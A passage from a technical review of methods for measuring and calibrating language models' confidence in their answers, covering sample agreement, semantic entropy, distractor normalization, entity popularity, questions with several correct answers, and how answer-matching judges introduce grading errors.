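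One score in the benchmark, claim-conditioned probability, is designed to remove the effect of wording. At each token, a separate model sorts the likely alternatives into those that keep the meaning and those that contradict it. The method uses this sorting to compute a confidence for each token, then multiplies the confidences together. The product still fell toward zero whether the response was right or wrong, because it shrinks as tokens are added. If every token has a confidence of 0.99, the product is 0.06 after 286 tokens and about 3 in 100 billion after 2,403. One sorting mistake can also ruin the whole product, and grammatical words add factors unrelated to the content.

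Even a one-token answer doesn't guarantee a useful probability. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues had models answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and used that letter's probability as the confidence score. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, raised ECE in most model families. On almost every question, many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter. Among models trained to reason at length, gpt-oss and Magistral showed the same collapse, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities more spread out. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they couldn't test it because the developers don't disclose how they trained the models. Where the scores have collapsed, they leave no ranking for temperature or Platt scaling to use.

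### Stated confidence and rival answers

A model can also assess an answer after writing it, either by stating its confidence as a number or by judging whether the answer is correct, as in the true-or-false score used on the mathematical problems. Wording matters less here because the model reads the answer as a whole. However, the method assumes that the model's judgment depends on what it learned about the subject in training, not on the claim's presence in the prompt.

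That assumption often fails. Wang and Stengel-Eskin give the example of a model with no information about the actor Kang Ji-hwan. It may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. They call this suggestibility and tested for it by having Qwen3-8B rate ten candidate answers, one at a time, for each of 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The total confidence across the ten candidates was higher on average when the model's own answer was wrong.

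Their method, distractor-normalized coherence (DINCO), corrects the score by dividing it by this total. It assumes that the model inflates its confidence in all rival claims about a subject by roughly the same factor $\beta$. If exactly one of the claims is true, the uninflated scores should add to 1, so the sum of the stated scores estimates $\beta$. Here the sum is 1.2, so the two scores of 0.6 become 0.5 each. If a third birth year also scored 0.6, each would fall to 0.33.

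In practice, the model has to generate the rivals, or distractors, and some will overlap with each other or with the original answer. The full formula for an answer $c_0$ with stated confidence $f(c_0)$ and a set of distractors $C$ is

$$f_{\text{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in C} f(c)\, w_{\text{unique}}(c)\, w_{\text{contra}}(c)\Bigr).$$

The weight $w_{\text{unique}}$ is small for a distractor that other distractors imply, and $w_{\text{contra}}$ is small for one that doesn't contradict the answer. Both weights come from a natural language inference model, a small model that estimates whether one statement implies or contradicts another. DINCO then averages the normalized score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer. In the main tests, it used five distractors and five sampled answers.

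| Model and dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement of 10 samples | Normalization alone | Full DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.240 / 0.817 | 0.236 / 0.785 | 0.171 / 0.853 | 0.097 / 0.879 |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 0.547 / 0.644 | 0.220 / 0.750 | 0.164 / 0.729 | 0.089 / 0.786 |
| Qwen3-8B, biographies | 0.433 / 0.625 | 0.162 / 0.771 | 0.191 / 0.681 | 0.076 / 0.767 |
| Gemma-3-4B, biographies | 0.527 / 0.683 | 0.197 / 0.787 | 0.123 / 0.726 | 0.172 / 0.793 |

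Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC. Normalization can improve the ranking because the confidence in the distractors is new information. It also breaks ties. On TriviaQA, a third of all pairs of answers had identical raw confidence scores from Qwen3-8B, while almost none did with DINCO. Agreement among even 100 samples performed worse than DINCO with five samples and five distractors.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin scored the biographies, which are long-form answers, one claim at a time. They used FActScore, which splits a biography into claims and checks each against Wikipedia, and generated distractors for each claim separately. Full DINCO had a lower ECE than agreement alone for both models, but the ranking of claims hardly changed, with AUROC going from 0.771 to 0.767 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.787 to 0.793 for Gemma-3-4B. On short answers, DINCO had a higher AUROC than agreement for every model in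 the main results, by 0.014 to 0.104. For Gemma's biographies, normalization alone had a lower ECE than the full method but ranked the claims less well.

Averaging the confidence scores of all the claims in a biography gives a score for the whole text. For raw stated confidence, this average had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were true (0.07 for Qwen3-8B and −0.08 for Gemma-3-4B). With DINCO, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.72, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 for agreement alone.

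DINCO needs rival answers that exclude one another, and entity questions have plenty. A person has one birth year, so every other year is a rival. Removing the weights shows how much this exclusivity matters, even for short answers. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin did so, the ECE of normalization alone on TriviaQA rose from 0.171 to 0.358, worse than the raw scores' 0.240.

Sentence answers have fewer clear rivals than entity answers. For the question about watermelon seeds, "The seeds pass through the digestive system" and "nothing happens to you" are different answers, but both can be true. If the method counts the second as a rival, it lowers the confidence of a correct answer. If the weights correctly exclude it and no real rival is left, $\beta$ stays at 1 and the inflated score is not corrected. The idea of a rival doesn't work for whole biographies, since two biographies can contradict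 each other on one date and both be mostly right.

### Popularity of the entities

Information from outside the model can also help. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, studied questions about who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. Their raw confidence score is the average token probability of the answer, and they add three measures of popularity:

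- the popularity of the entity in the question, which they measure by the number of links from its Wikidata entry to pages in different language versions of Wikipedia;
- the popularity of the entity in the model's answer, measured the same way;
- co-occurrence, the number of Wikipedia documents that mention both entities.

These measures stand in for how often the entities appeared in the model's training data, since those data are not public. They are relevant because wrong answers follow patterns. Roughly 40% to 70% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were more popular than the correct one. Some 20% to 40% appeared with the question's entity more often than the correct answer did, as when a model names a film's producer instead of its director. Among ChatGPT's wrong answers about songs, confidence also correlated with co-occurrence, at 0.66 after controlling for the other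 two measures. For birthplaces the correlation was only 0.04, probably because few documents mention both a player and the city.

Ni and colleagues trained a small neural network on graded answers to estimate the probability that an answer is correct from its raw confidence and one or more popularity measures. They also trained the same network with confidence as its only input, to separate the effect of popularity from that of ordinary recalibration. The figures below are averages over the models and the three datasets.

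| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probability | 0.356 | 0.322 | 0.839 |
| Platt scaling | 0.105 | 0.172 | 0.839 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.038 | 0.156 | 0.837 |
| Network, confidence only | 0.052 | 0.158 | 0.840 |
| Network, confidence and co-occurrence | 0.050 | 0.123 | 0.877 |

The paper's abstract credits popularity with reducing ECE from 0.356 to 0.050, but nearly all of that reduction comes from fitting any recalibration map, with or without popularity. Popularity improves discrimination between right and wrong answers. These tests used partly artificial base rates, because Ni and colleagues dropped answers until half were correct whenever a model was right on fewer than 25% or more than 75% of a dataset. With the original base rates, adding co-occurrence slightly raised ECE, from 0.031 to 0.041, but still improved AUROC from 0.835 to 0.876.

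Popularity is useful only if there is an entity to look up, and the gain depends on the relation. Ni and colleagues set a threshold on the confidence score and measured the share of answers it correctly classified as right or wrong. Adding co-occurrence raised this share from 81.9% to 89.5% for films but only from 68.7% to 69.9% for birthplaces. Letting the model estimate popularity itself removes the need for an external source but loses most of the gain. Averaged over the datasets, the share rose from 77.1% to 79.0% with the model's own estimates of all three measures and to 83.7% with the real counts.

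An answer such as "the seeds pass through the digestive system" has no Wikidata entry, and the number of documents that mention both seeds and digestion is weak evidence of whether it is true. A biography names many entities, but a popular entity may appear in a true claim, a false claim or both. Ni and colleagues restrict their findings to questions about entities and leave open-ended generation for later work.

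### Agreement among samples

Another approach is to ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. A semantic-equivalence judge sorts the $N$ sampled answers into semantic clusters, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If cluster $k$ contains $n_k$ samples, its frequency is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{n_k}{N},$$

and the frequency of the largest cluster serves as the confidence score. This removes the wording problem of token probability, provided that the judge groups the answers correctly, which becomes harder as they get longer.

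A related measure, semantic entropy, takes the spread over all clusters into account. In its simplest form, it is

$$H = -\sum_k \hat{p}_k \ln \hat{p}_k.$$

If ten answers split seven to three, the largest cluster has a frequency of 0.7 and the entropy is 0.61. If the other three answers all differ, the frequency is still 0.7, but the entropy rises to 0.94. Entropy is zero when all the answers agree and can exceed 1, so it must be mapped to a confidence score.

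Agreement measures how consistently a model gives an answer, not whether the answer is correct. A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so whether a frequency of 0.7 corresponds to 70% accuracy depends on the model and the questions.

### When agreement matches accuracy

Nakkiran and colleagues offer a theory of when the two should match in base models, which have only been trained to predict the next token of existing text. The training loss is the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually followed.

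Suppose a base model puts 70% on its most likely meaning for a certain group of questions, but that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.7 - 0.4 \ln 0.3 \approx 0.696.$$

Lowering the probability of every string with that meaning, until they add up to 60%, reduces it to

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.673.$$

The model could therefore have reached a lower loss just by being less confident. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial proofs, that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

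How easily a model can learn this adjustment depends on what it can predict before it starts to write. To make all "Paris" answers less likely, it has to change the probability of the first token, which may be "Paris", "It" or "The". It can do that only if it can already estimate from the question how likely it is to answer "Paris". So the theory predicts that a base model will be calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the correct one.

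They tested this in over 650 experiments, using models with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters on TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of math problems. Each model answered every question 50 times. One prompt asked for a word or phrase, another for a full sentence, and a third for step-by-step reasoning. Nearly all base models were well calibrated with the first two prompts, whatever their size.

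The result for sentences suggests that length alone does not spoil calibration. Writing "The capital of France is Paris" instead of "Paris" did no harm once a judge had reduced both to the same short answer. But these sentences still answer entity questions, so they show only that agreement still works when there are extra words around a name. They don't show whether it works when the content of the answer is itself a sentence, as in an explanation of what watermelon seeds do in the stomach.

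Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration on the mathematical problems, as the theory predicts, because a model usually can't predict the result of a calculation before doing it. Base models became underconfident. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right, but often well under 100% of the samples agreed on it. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained small add-ons on this dataset to predict a model's final answers directly from the question. The better the add-on predicted those answers, the better calibrated the model was.

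Training after the base stage can also break calibration. The base version of Mistral-7B was fairly well calibrated, and so was a version fine-tuned to imitate example responses. A third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse responses), was clearly miscalibrated. Unlike the earlier stages of training, preference optimization does not use the next-token loss on which the theory relies. Many other models tuned for use as assistants were also overconfident.

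This matters because people mostly use models that have had such training. The theory also applies only to questions similar to the training text, and Nakkiran and colleagues would expect different behavior on the TruthfulQA dataset.

The scientific-question benchmark seems to contradict the results on reasoning and later training. All 12 of its models had gone through instruction or reasoning training and reasoned at length, yet Müller and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples was the only well-calibrated score of the four they tested. The measure may explain part of the difference. To compare methods, they correlated each bin's confidence with its accuracy. That correlation would be perfect even if every score were 0.3 too high, so it can show that accuracy rises with agreement but not that the two are equal. Their calibration plots do test equality, and they describe the plots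 as well aligned. Grouping the samples by answer was also unusually easy, since each response came down to a number or a yes-or-no judgment, and they say it would be harder for open-ended answers.

### Estimating agreement from a limited number of samples

Wang, Xiao and colleagues provide evidence on commercial models. Their framework, Sem-ECE, computes ECE from cluster frequencies. They first address a bias in estimating confidence. The true confidence is the unknown probability of the model's most likely meaning. The frequency of the largest cluster overestimates it on average, because the same samples are used both to identify that cluster and to measure its frequency.

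Take a model that gives two answers with equal probability, and draw four samples. The true probability of the top answer is 0.5.

| Split of the four samples | Probability | Frequency of the top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 0 | 1/8 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| 2 to 2 | 3/8 | 0.50 |

The expected frequency is $\tfrac{1}{8}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.75) + \tfrac{3}{8}(0.5) \approx 0.69$. The largest cluster's frequency can't fall below 0.5 here, so chance can raise the estimate but not lower it.

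Their alternative is to choose the answer with one set of samples and measure its frequency in another. In this example, the expected frequency is then exactly 0.5. The held-out estimate has its own bias, however, because the most common answer in the first set may not be the most likely one overall. Suppose two answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the choice between them is based on three samples. The less likely answer has a majority 35% of the time, so the expected held-out frequency is 0.53, while the same-sample estimate would average 0.76. Both biases shrink as the number of samples grows, and they shrink fastest when one answer is much more likely than the others.

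Wang, Xiao and colleagues drew 50 samples per question from five commercial models. The same-sample estimate used all 50. For the held-out estimate, they split the samples into halves of 25 and averaged over ten random splits. They also asked each model to state its confidence and averaged the stated values. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence, the same-sample estimate and the held-out estimate, in that order.

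| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.515 / 0.198 / 0.179 | 0.680 / 0.470 / 0.452 | 0.376 / 0.272 / 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.203 / 0.353 / 0.345 | 0.456 / 0.457 / 0.440 | 0.277 / 0.397 / 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.377 / 0.181 / 0.172 | 0.792 / 0.536 / 0.523 | 0.459 / 0.313 / 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.606 / 0.365 / 0.349 | 0.732 / 0.598 / 0.584 | 0.431 / 0.313 / 0.302 |
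| Mistral Large | 0.602 / 0.522 / 0.512 | 0.814 / 0.687 / 0.675 | 0.472 / 0.480 / 0.474 |

The held-out estimate has the lowest error in 12 of the 15 cases, and stated confidence has the lowest in the other three. The comparison is somewhat unfair to stated confidence because Wang, Xiao and colleagues counted it as 1.0 whenever their program couldn't find a number in the response. The two frequency estimates differ by 0.006 to 0.020, so with 50 samples the choice between them matters little.

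The errors are large even though nearly all of these questions have short answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, the lowest error for any model is 0.440. Claude Opus 4.6 illustrates the cause, since on SimpleQA it often repeated the same wrong name. Its most common answer had an average frequency of 0.835 but was right only 48.2% of the time. The difference, 0.353, equals the ECE of the same-sample estimate, so agreement was too high across nearly the whole range of scores. The model's stated confidence was lower and happened to be closer to its accuracy.

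Commercial models therefore still need recalibration when their confidence scores come from sampling. For short answers, sampling provides a well-defined score to recalibrate, because a judge can usually tell whether two names refer to the same thing.

### Questions with several correct answers

Measuring confidence by agreement also relies on there being only one correct answer, and even some entity questions have several. If a model is asked to name one person who won the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, it may say Martin Perl in half the samples and Frederick Reines in the other half. The two shared the prize, so every sample is right, but the largest cluster has a frequency of only 0.5.

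Wang, Ni and colleagues built the MACE dataset to measure this effect (*Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, 2026). Its 12,000 questions cover six subjects, including awards, political offices and rivers, and each has one, two, four or six correct answers. For many questions, the number of correct answers depends only on a range in the question, such as the years in which someone could have won an award, so the type of knowledge stays the same. The percentages below are for Llama-3.1-70B.

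| Number of correct answers | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Stated confidence | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
| Probability of "true" when judging the answer | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |

Questions with more correct answers are easier, but agreement on them is lower. Average agreement is about three points above accuracy when a question has one correct answer and about 26 points below when it has six. Stated confidence barely changes and is far too high throughout.

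This effect is stronger in larger models. As the number of correct answers to a question rose from one to six, agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model's greater knowledge, which leads it to give high probability to more of the correct names and so spreads its samples over more of them.

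A single recalibration map can't repair this, because the same agreement can mean different things on different questions. At an agreement of 0.4, the model may be guessing, or it may be alternating between several correct names. Mixing questions that have one correct answer with questions that have several therefore harms discrimination as well as calibration. For Llama-3.1-70B, the AUROC of agreement was 0.802 on questions with one correct answer and 0.753 on a mixture of all four kinds of question. Separate maps for each kind, as in QA-calibration, would help, but a user rarely knows how many correct answers a question has.

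The remedy that Wang, Ni and colleagues propose, semantic confidence aggregation (SCA), adds up the probabilities of all the likely answers instead of taking only the top one. Each cluster $C_m$ gets the sum of the token-based probabilities $p(s)$ of the strings in it, and the confidence score is the total over all clusters above a threshold $\tau$:

$$P(C_m) = \sum_{s \in C_m} p(s), \qquad \text{confidence} = \sum_{m:\, P(C_m) > \tau} P(C_m)$$

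A model that has learned several correct names should give each of them a sizable probability, while a model that is guessing should spread its probability thinly over many. For example, four names at 0.2 each add up to 0.8, but ten different names at 0.02 each, drawn from a much longer list of guesses, add up to only 0.2. A threshold of zero worked about as well as the best threshold, so the clusters were unnecessary.

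SCA did slightly better than agreement on the mixture of all four kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.767 compared with 0.753. On questions with one correct answer, the two were nearly equal, at 0.805 and 0.802. Wang, Ni and colleagues call these AUROC results calibration, but the score would still need recalibration. Taken literally, their formula can even give a total above 1 if the same string occurs in several samples.

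SCA is also unlikely to work beyond the short factual answers it was tested on, because it relies on token probability. A correct name can have a probability of 0.2, but a particular 30-word explanation may have one below one in a million. The probabilities of ten sampled explanations would then add up to almost zero, whether the explanations were right or wrong. Acceptable explanations also tend to differ in content as well as wording, so low agreement among sampled explanations is weak evidence of error.

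## How judges decide whether two answers mean the same

A semantic-equivalence judge can grade an answer against the reference answer, which determines whether it counts as correct, and can group sampled answers that mean the same, which determines the confidence score. Methods that use stated confidence or token probability need a judge only for grading, but sampling methods need one for both.

Grading an answer and grouping answers by meaning require different comparisons. In grading, an answer is right if it contains what the reference requires and doesn't contradict it, even if it adds detail, as when the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "Paris, on the Seine". In grouping, two answers match only if each implies the other. Matching also has to be transitive, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C, because otherwise the answers don't fall into clear groups.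 Matches between sentences often aren't transitive, though matches between names nearly always are.

### Five ways to compare two answers

The simplest judge is exact match, which accepts an answer only if it is identical to the reference, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. It accepts "Paris" but rejects "It's Paris" unless the dataset lists that form as an alias.

Token-overlap F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision (the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer):

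$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times \text{shared words}}{\text{words in answer} + \text{words in reference}}$$

The judge accepts the answer if F1 reaches a threshold. ROUGE-L is similar but counts shared words only when they appear in the same order.

| Reference | Answer | Should it match? | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
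| Paris | It's Paris | Yes | 0.67 | 1 |
| Taoiseach of Ireland | A 30-word sentence that restates the question and names the office | Yes | 0.18 | 1 |
| The seeds pass through your digestive system | They come out undigested | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The seeds pass through your digestive system | The seeds do not pass through your digestive system | No | 0.88 | 1 |

*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports the answer in the second row, which Llama-3.1-8B gave when asked which office the politician Charles Haughey held in 1989. Even when a question asks for an entity, a model can put enough extra words around the name to fail an overlap test. In the last row, a single "not" reverses the meaning but barely changes the score.

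Embedding similarity can detect when different words have similar meanings. SentenceBERT, for example, turns each answer into a list of numbers and measures the angle between the two lists. But answers about the same subject often get similar lists even when they contradict each other, because the contradiction can be as small as one digit, as in "born in 1980" and "born in 1990".

An entailment model, such as the natural language inference model that DINCO uses to weigh rival answers, is better suited to detecting contradictions. To group answers, an early method for measuring uncertainty over meanings counted two as matching if each implied the other. This two-way test is strict about detail. "They come out undigested" doesn't strictly imply "they pass through your digestive system", so the test may separate two acceptable answers. AlignScore, which was trained to check one text against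 another, is broadly the same kind of model.

The last option is to ask a general-purpose language model, which gives a verdict directly. Most of the other methods return a number, so someone has to choose a threshold, and studies that choose different thresholds can grade the same answer differently. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) surveyed earlier studies of confidence and found that their thresholds varied widely. Several used ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, others tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0, one used token F1 with 0.3, and one used SentenceBERT with 0.9.

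### What a judge prompt asks for

Yu and colleagues use the same prompt to group sampled answers by meaning and to grade them against a reference answer. They give GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, the question and two responses, and ask whether the responses "convey the same meaning". The model must reply yes or no. The first response is always a sampled answer, and the second is either another sampled answer, for grouping, or the reference, for grading.

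The judge is also prompted to consider only the similarity between the two answers and not to use its own knowledge, presumably to stop it from overruling the reference. But comparing meanings takes some knowledge. In one set of answers about Haughey, the first was "Taoiseach" and another was "The Prime Minister of Ireland". The judge put them in the same cluster, which must have required knowledge or a guess that the Irish word refers to that office.

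The prompt does not define "the same meaning" or cover an answer that adds a detail, omits one or is partly right. Such cases are uncommon with names but do occur. One question asked how many seasons of *The Smurfs* there are. The reference answer was 9, and 15 of Llama's 16 sampled answers gave that number. The other answer also gave nine seasons for the original series but invented a second series, also with nine seasons. The judge graded this answer as wrong and put it in a separate cluster. That verdict is defensible, though a judge that checked only the number would have accepted the answer. Yu and colleagues use $\exp(-H)$ as the confidence score, where $H$ is semantic entropy, and the separate cluster lowered the score from 1 to 0.79.

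*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o as the judge, with separate prompts for grading and grouping answers. The grading prompt contains one answer and the reference, and the judge returns a 1 or a 0. The grouping prompt contains ten sampled answers, which the judge sorts into groups in a single call instead of making 45 pairwise comparisons.

Under both prompts, the judge should ignore differences in wording, length, filler words and "strengtheners or weakeners" such as "maybe". The prompts also give the same six examples. "Mount Everest" matches "Everest", while "Mars" doesn't match "Maybe Venus". "Paris" matches "The capital of France", which requires the judge to use knowledge that the prompt by Yu and colleagues rules out.

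All six examples involve names, and the rules suit names well. A longer way of writing "Everest" adds no claim, so a judge can safely ignore length. But a longer explanation usually makes more claims, so a judge that ignores length may accept an answer that includes a false one. The rule about strengtheners could also lead the judge to ignore hedges and wrongly treat "these seeds sometimes sprout" and "these seeds always sprout" as the same claim. Xia and colleagues tested only fact-based questions in English, and they caution that open-ended tasks may give different results and that the judge may be biased.

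### How grading errors enter calibration

A judge can make two kinds of grading error. Let $m$ be the share of right answers that it rejects and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the true accuracy is $a$, the observed accuracy is

$$a_{\text{obs}} = (1-m)\,a + f\,(1-a).$$

| True accuracy | Observed, with $m = f = 0.02$ | Observed, with $m = 0.25$ and $f = 0.20$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.212 | 0.310 |
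| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.475 |
| 0.9 | 0.884 | 0.695 |

The error rates in the middle column are plausible for names, where most verdicts are obvious, and they have little effect. Those in the last column illustrate a judge that often misjudges paraphrases and partly right answers. The effect also depends on the true accuracy. Near 0.5, the two kinds of error almost cancel out, but at 0.9 they don't, because there are far more right answers to reject by mistake than wrong ones to accept.

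Recalibration can't correct these errors because it learns from the judge's grades. Suppose a group of answers has a raw score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, so the scores need no adjustment. The less accurate judge grades only 69.5% of the answers as right, and a recalibration map fitted to its grades lowers the group's score to 0.695. If the same judge grades the test answers, ECE will be close to zero even though the new scores are about 0.2 too low. The map would give answers that are always right a score of only 0.75, and answers that are always wrong a score of 0.20.

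If people grade a sample of the same answers, researchers can estimate $m$ and $f$ and solve for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{a_{\text{obs}} - f}{1 - m - f}$$

This corrects an observed accuracy of 0.695 to 0.9. However, the judge may make more errors on sentences than on names, so the correction needs error rates measured on a human-graded sample of the same kind of answer.

Grading errors also affect the measured AUROC. Let $r_1$ be the share of accepted answers that are truly right and $r_0$ the share of rejected answers that are truly right. If the errors are unrelated to the confidence score, then

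$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{obs}} = 0.5 + (\mathrm{AUROC} - 0.5)(r_1 - r_0).$$

If half the answers are right and a confidence score's true AUROC is 0.80, its measured AUROC is 0.79 with the more accurate judge and 0.67 with the less accurate one. A score that works equally well on names and sentences could therefore seem to work worse on sentences just because sentences are harder to grade.

### When grading errors depend on length

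In the last formula, the factor $r_1 - r_0$ depends only on the judge and the answers, so grading errors unrelated to the confidence scores pull every method's result toward 0.5 without changing the order of the methods. Santilli and colleagues show that this order is no longer guaranteed when the grading errors and the confidence scores have a common cause, such as answer length.

Suppose a test set has 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, with half of each group short and half long. A method that gives high confidence to short answers and low confidence to long ones does no better than chance, with a true AUROC of 0.5. If the judge wrongly rejects half of the long right answers, it accepts 50 short and 25 long answers and rejects 50 short and 75 long ones. The measured AUROC rises to 0.63 because the judge's errors fall on long answers, which the method gives low confidence.

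Sequence probability, the product of all the token probabilities, falls as an answer gets longer, and so does ROUGE-L F1 when the reference is short. Santilli and colleagues checked whether such biases distort published comparisons by testing eight confidence methods on four models and four question-answering datasets whose questions have a single, well-defined answer. They graded the answers with seven functions based on word overlap, embeddings or language models, and compared each method's AUROC under each function. Both the AUROC values and the ranking of the methods changed with the grading function.

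To learn which rankings to trust, they had four people grade each of 450 answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is a useful check on a judge that gives nearly every answer the same grade. If 80% of the answers are right, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 80% of the time but has a kappa of 0.

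The prompted language model and AlignScore agreed best with human judgments. ROUGE-L recall came next, with a threshold of 1, which requires every word of the reference to appear in the answer in the right order. Most of the other overlap and embedding measures agreed poorly with human judgments, and some not at all, because the usual thresholds gave almost every answer the same grade. The best threshold also varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were, so a threshold tuned on one dataset may not work on another.

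The length bias is clearest in two baselines from Santilli and colleagues, which used only the number of tokens or characters in an answer as its confidence score. These baselines were competitive with real methods when answers were graded by word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when a language model graded them. Sequence probability was among the methods whose ranking changed most. Its good results in some earlier comparisons may therefore come partly from both the method and the grader scoring short answers higher.

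Santilli and colleagues recommend language-model judges but advise checking them against human grades before using them on a new task. ROUGE-L recall has no direct length bias, but a model can exploit it by listing several candidate answers, one of which is right. Language-model judges may share other biases with a confidence method, such as a preference for a certain style, especially if the same model both grades the answers and estimates confidence.

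Every question in the study has one answer, so a longer response usually says the same thing in more words. The finding that language-model judges have little length bias therefore applies to wordy answers. It doesn't show how well the judges grade answers that are longer because they make more claims. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on paragraphs, but they used a six-point scale, so their results aren't directly comparable.

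### How samples become clusters

Grouping starts with judging whether pairs of answers mean the same. Yu and colleagues go through the sampled answers in order. The first answer starts a cluster. Each later answer joins the first cluster whose first member it matches, or starts a new cluster if it matches none. Because each answer is compared only with the first member of a cluster, the result can depend on the order of the samples.

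Consider three answers about watermelon seeds:

- A: "They pass through your digestive system."
- B: "They pass through your digestive system and come out whole."
- C: "They come out whole."

Suppose the judge matches answer A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Each verdict is reasonable on its own, because B shares a point with each of the others, while A and C have different content.

| First answer sampled | Clusters | $\exp(-H)$ |
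|---|---|---|
| A | A and B together, C alone | 0.53 |
| B | A, B and C together | 1.00 |
| C | B and C together, A alone | 0.53 |

The model, the answers and the verdicts are the same in every row, but the confidence score is nearly twice as high when B comes first. The largest cluster changes too, so a system that returns the most common answer may return a different one. A recalibration map can't remove this randomness, because it receives only the final score.

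Judges can also give conflicting or doubtful verdicts on names, though mostly when the names are nearly identical. Asked for a memorial park in Omaha, a model trained by Yu and colleagues made 16 wrong guesses. They report eleven clusters and a confidence of 0.105. Those figures are consistent with the judge merging "Fontenberry Park" with "Fontenberry Memorial Park" but keeping "Fontenelle Park" apart from "Fontenello Park", which looks like a misspelling of the same name.

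Drawing more samples doesn't fix a judge's conflicting verdicts. Wang, Xiao and colleagues prove that sampling estimates approach the true confidence, but their proofs assume that every answer already belongs to a definite cluster. The proofs therefore cover the randomness of sampling but not the judge's errors.

### Word overlap compared with a language-model judge

With 16 samples per question, Yu and colleagues need 120 verdicts to compare every pair of answers for grouping, and another 16 for grading. To reduce that number, they tested whether token F1 could do the grouping while GPT-4.1 nano still did the grading.

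For each model family, Yu and colleagues chose the F1 threshold that best reproduced the language-model judge's verdicts on training samples. It was 0.50 for Llama and Mistral and 0.80 for Qwen. The comparison includes the original models and versions they trained to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones. HotpotQA's answers are short entities, while many of MS MARCO's are sentences. Each cell in the table gives AUROC with the language-model judge, then with F1.

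| Model | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.705 → 0.668 | 0.706 → 0.609 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.841 → 0.821 | 0.704 → 0.608 |
| Mistral-7B, original | 0.775 → 0.653 | 0.709 → 0.600 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 0.913 → 0.901 | 0.759 → 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 0.926 → 0.908 | 0.800 → 0.651 |
| Mistral-7B, trained | 0.871 → 0.852 | 0.735 → 0.604 |

For the trained models, using F1 worsens results by at most 0.019 on HotpotQA, but on MS MARCO it worsens them by 0.149 for Qwen, 0.131 for Mistral and only 0.037 for Llama. Yu and colleagues suggest that F1 splits paraphrased sentences into separate clusters because they share few words.

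The original models fit this explanation less well. All three lose about 0.10 on MS MARCO, but Mistral loses more on HotpotQA, 0.121. The reason may be that a model sometimes gives a bare name and sometimes restates the question, as in the long answer about Haughey, so two correct answers may share only a word or two. The trained models in the F1 comparison were also trained with F1, which rewarded correct answers for sharing words. They may have learned to phrase entity answers more consistently, which would explain why grouping by F1 did little harm on HotpotQA.

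Word overlap seems to be too poor a guide to meaning in MS MARCO answers, and the threshold is probably not the main cause of the loss there. Yu and colleagues also tested a score that uses neither a threshold nor clusters. It averages the word overlap of all pairs of samples, where overlap is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. For the original models, its AUROC on MS MARCO was between 0.60 and 0.63, close to the F1 results.

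In five of the six MS MARCO comparisons, the judge with the better AUROC has the worse ECE. For the original Mistral model, grouping answers by F1 improved ECE from 0.301 to 0.195 but worsened AUROC from 0.709 to 0.600. F1 is the cruder judge, yet it would look better on ECE alone. This is probably because the models were overconfident, and splitting clusters lowers the confidence score whether or not the split is justified.

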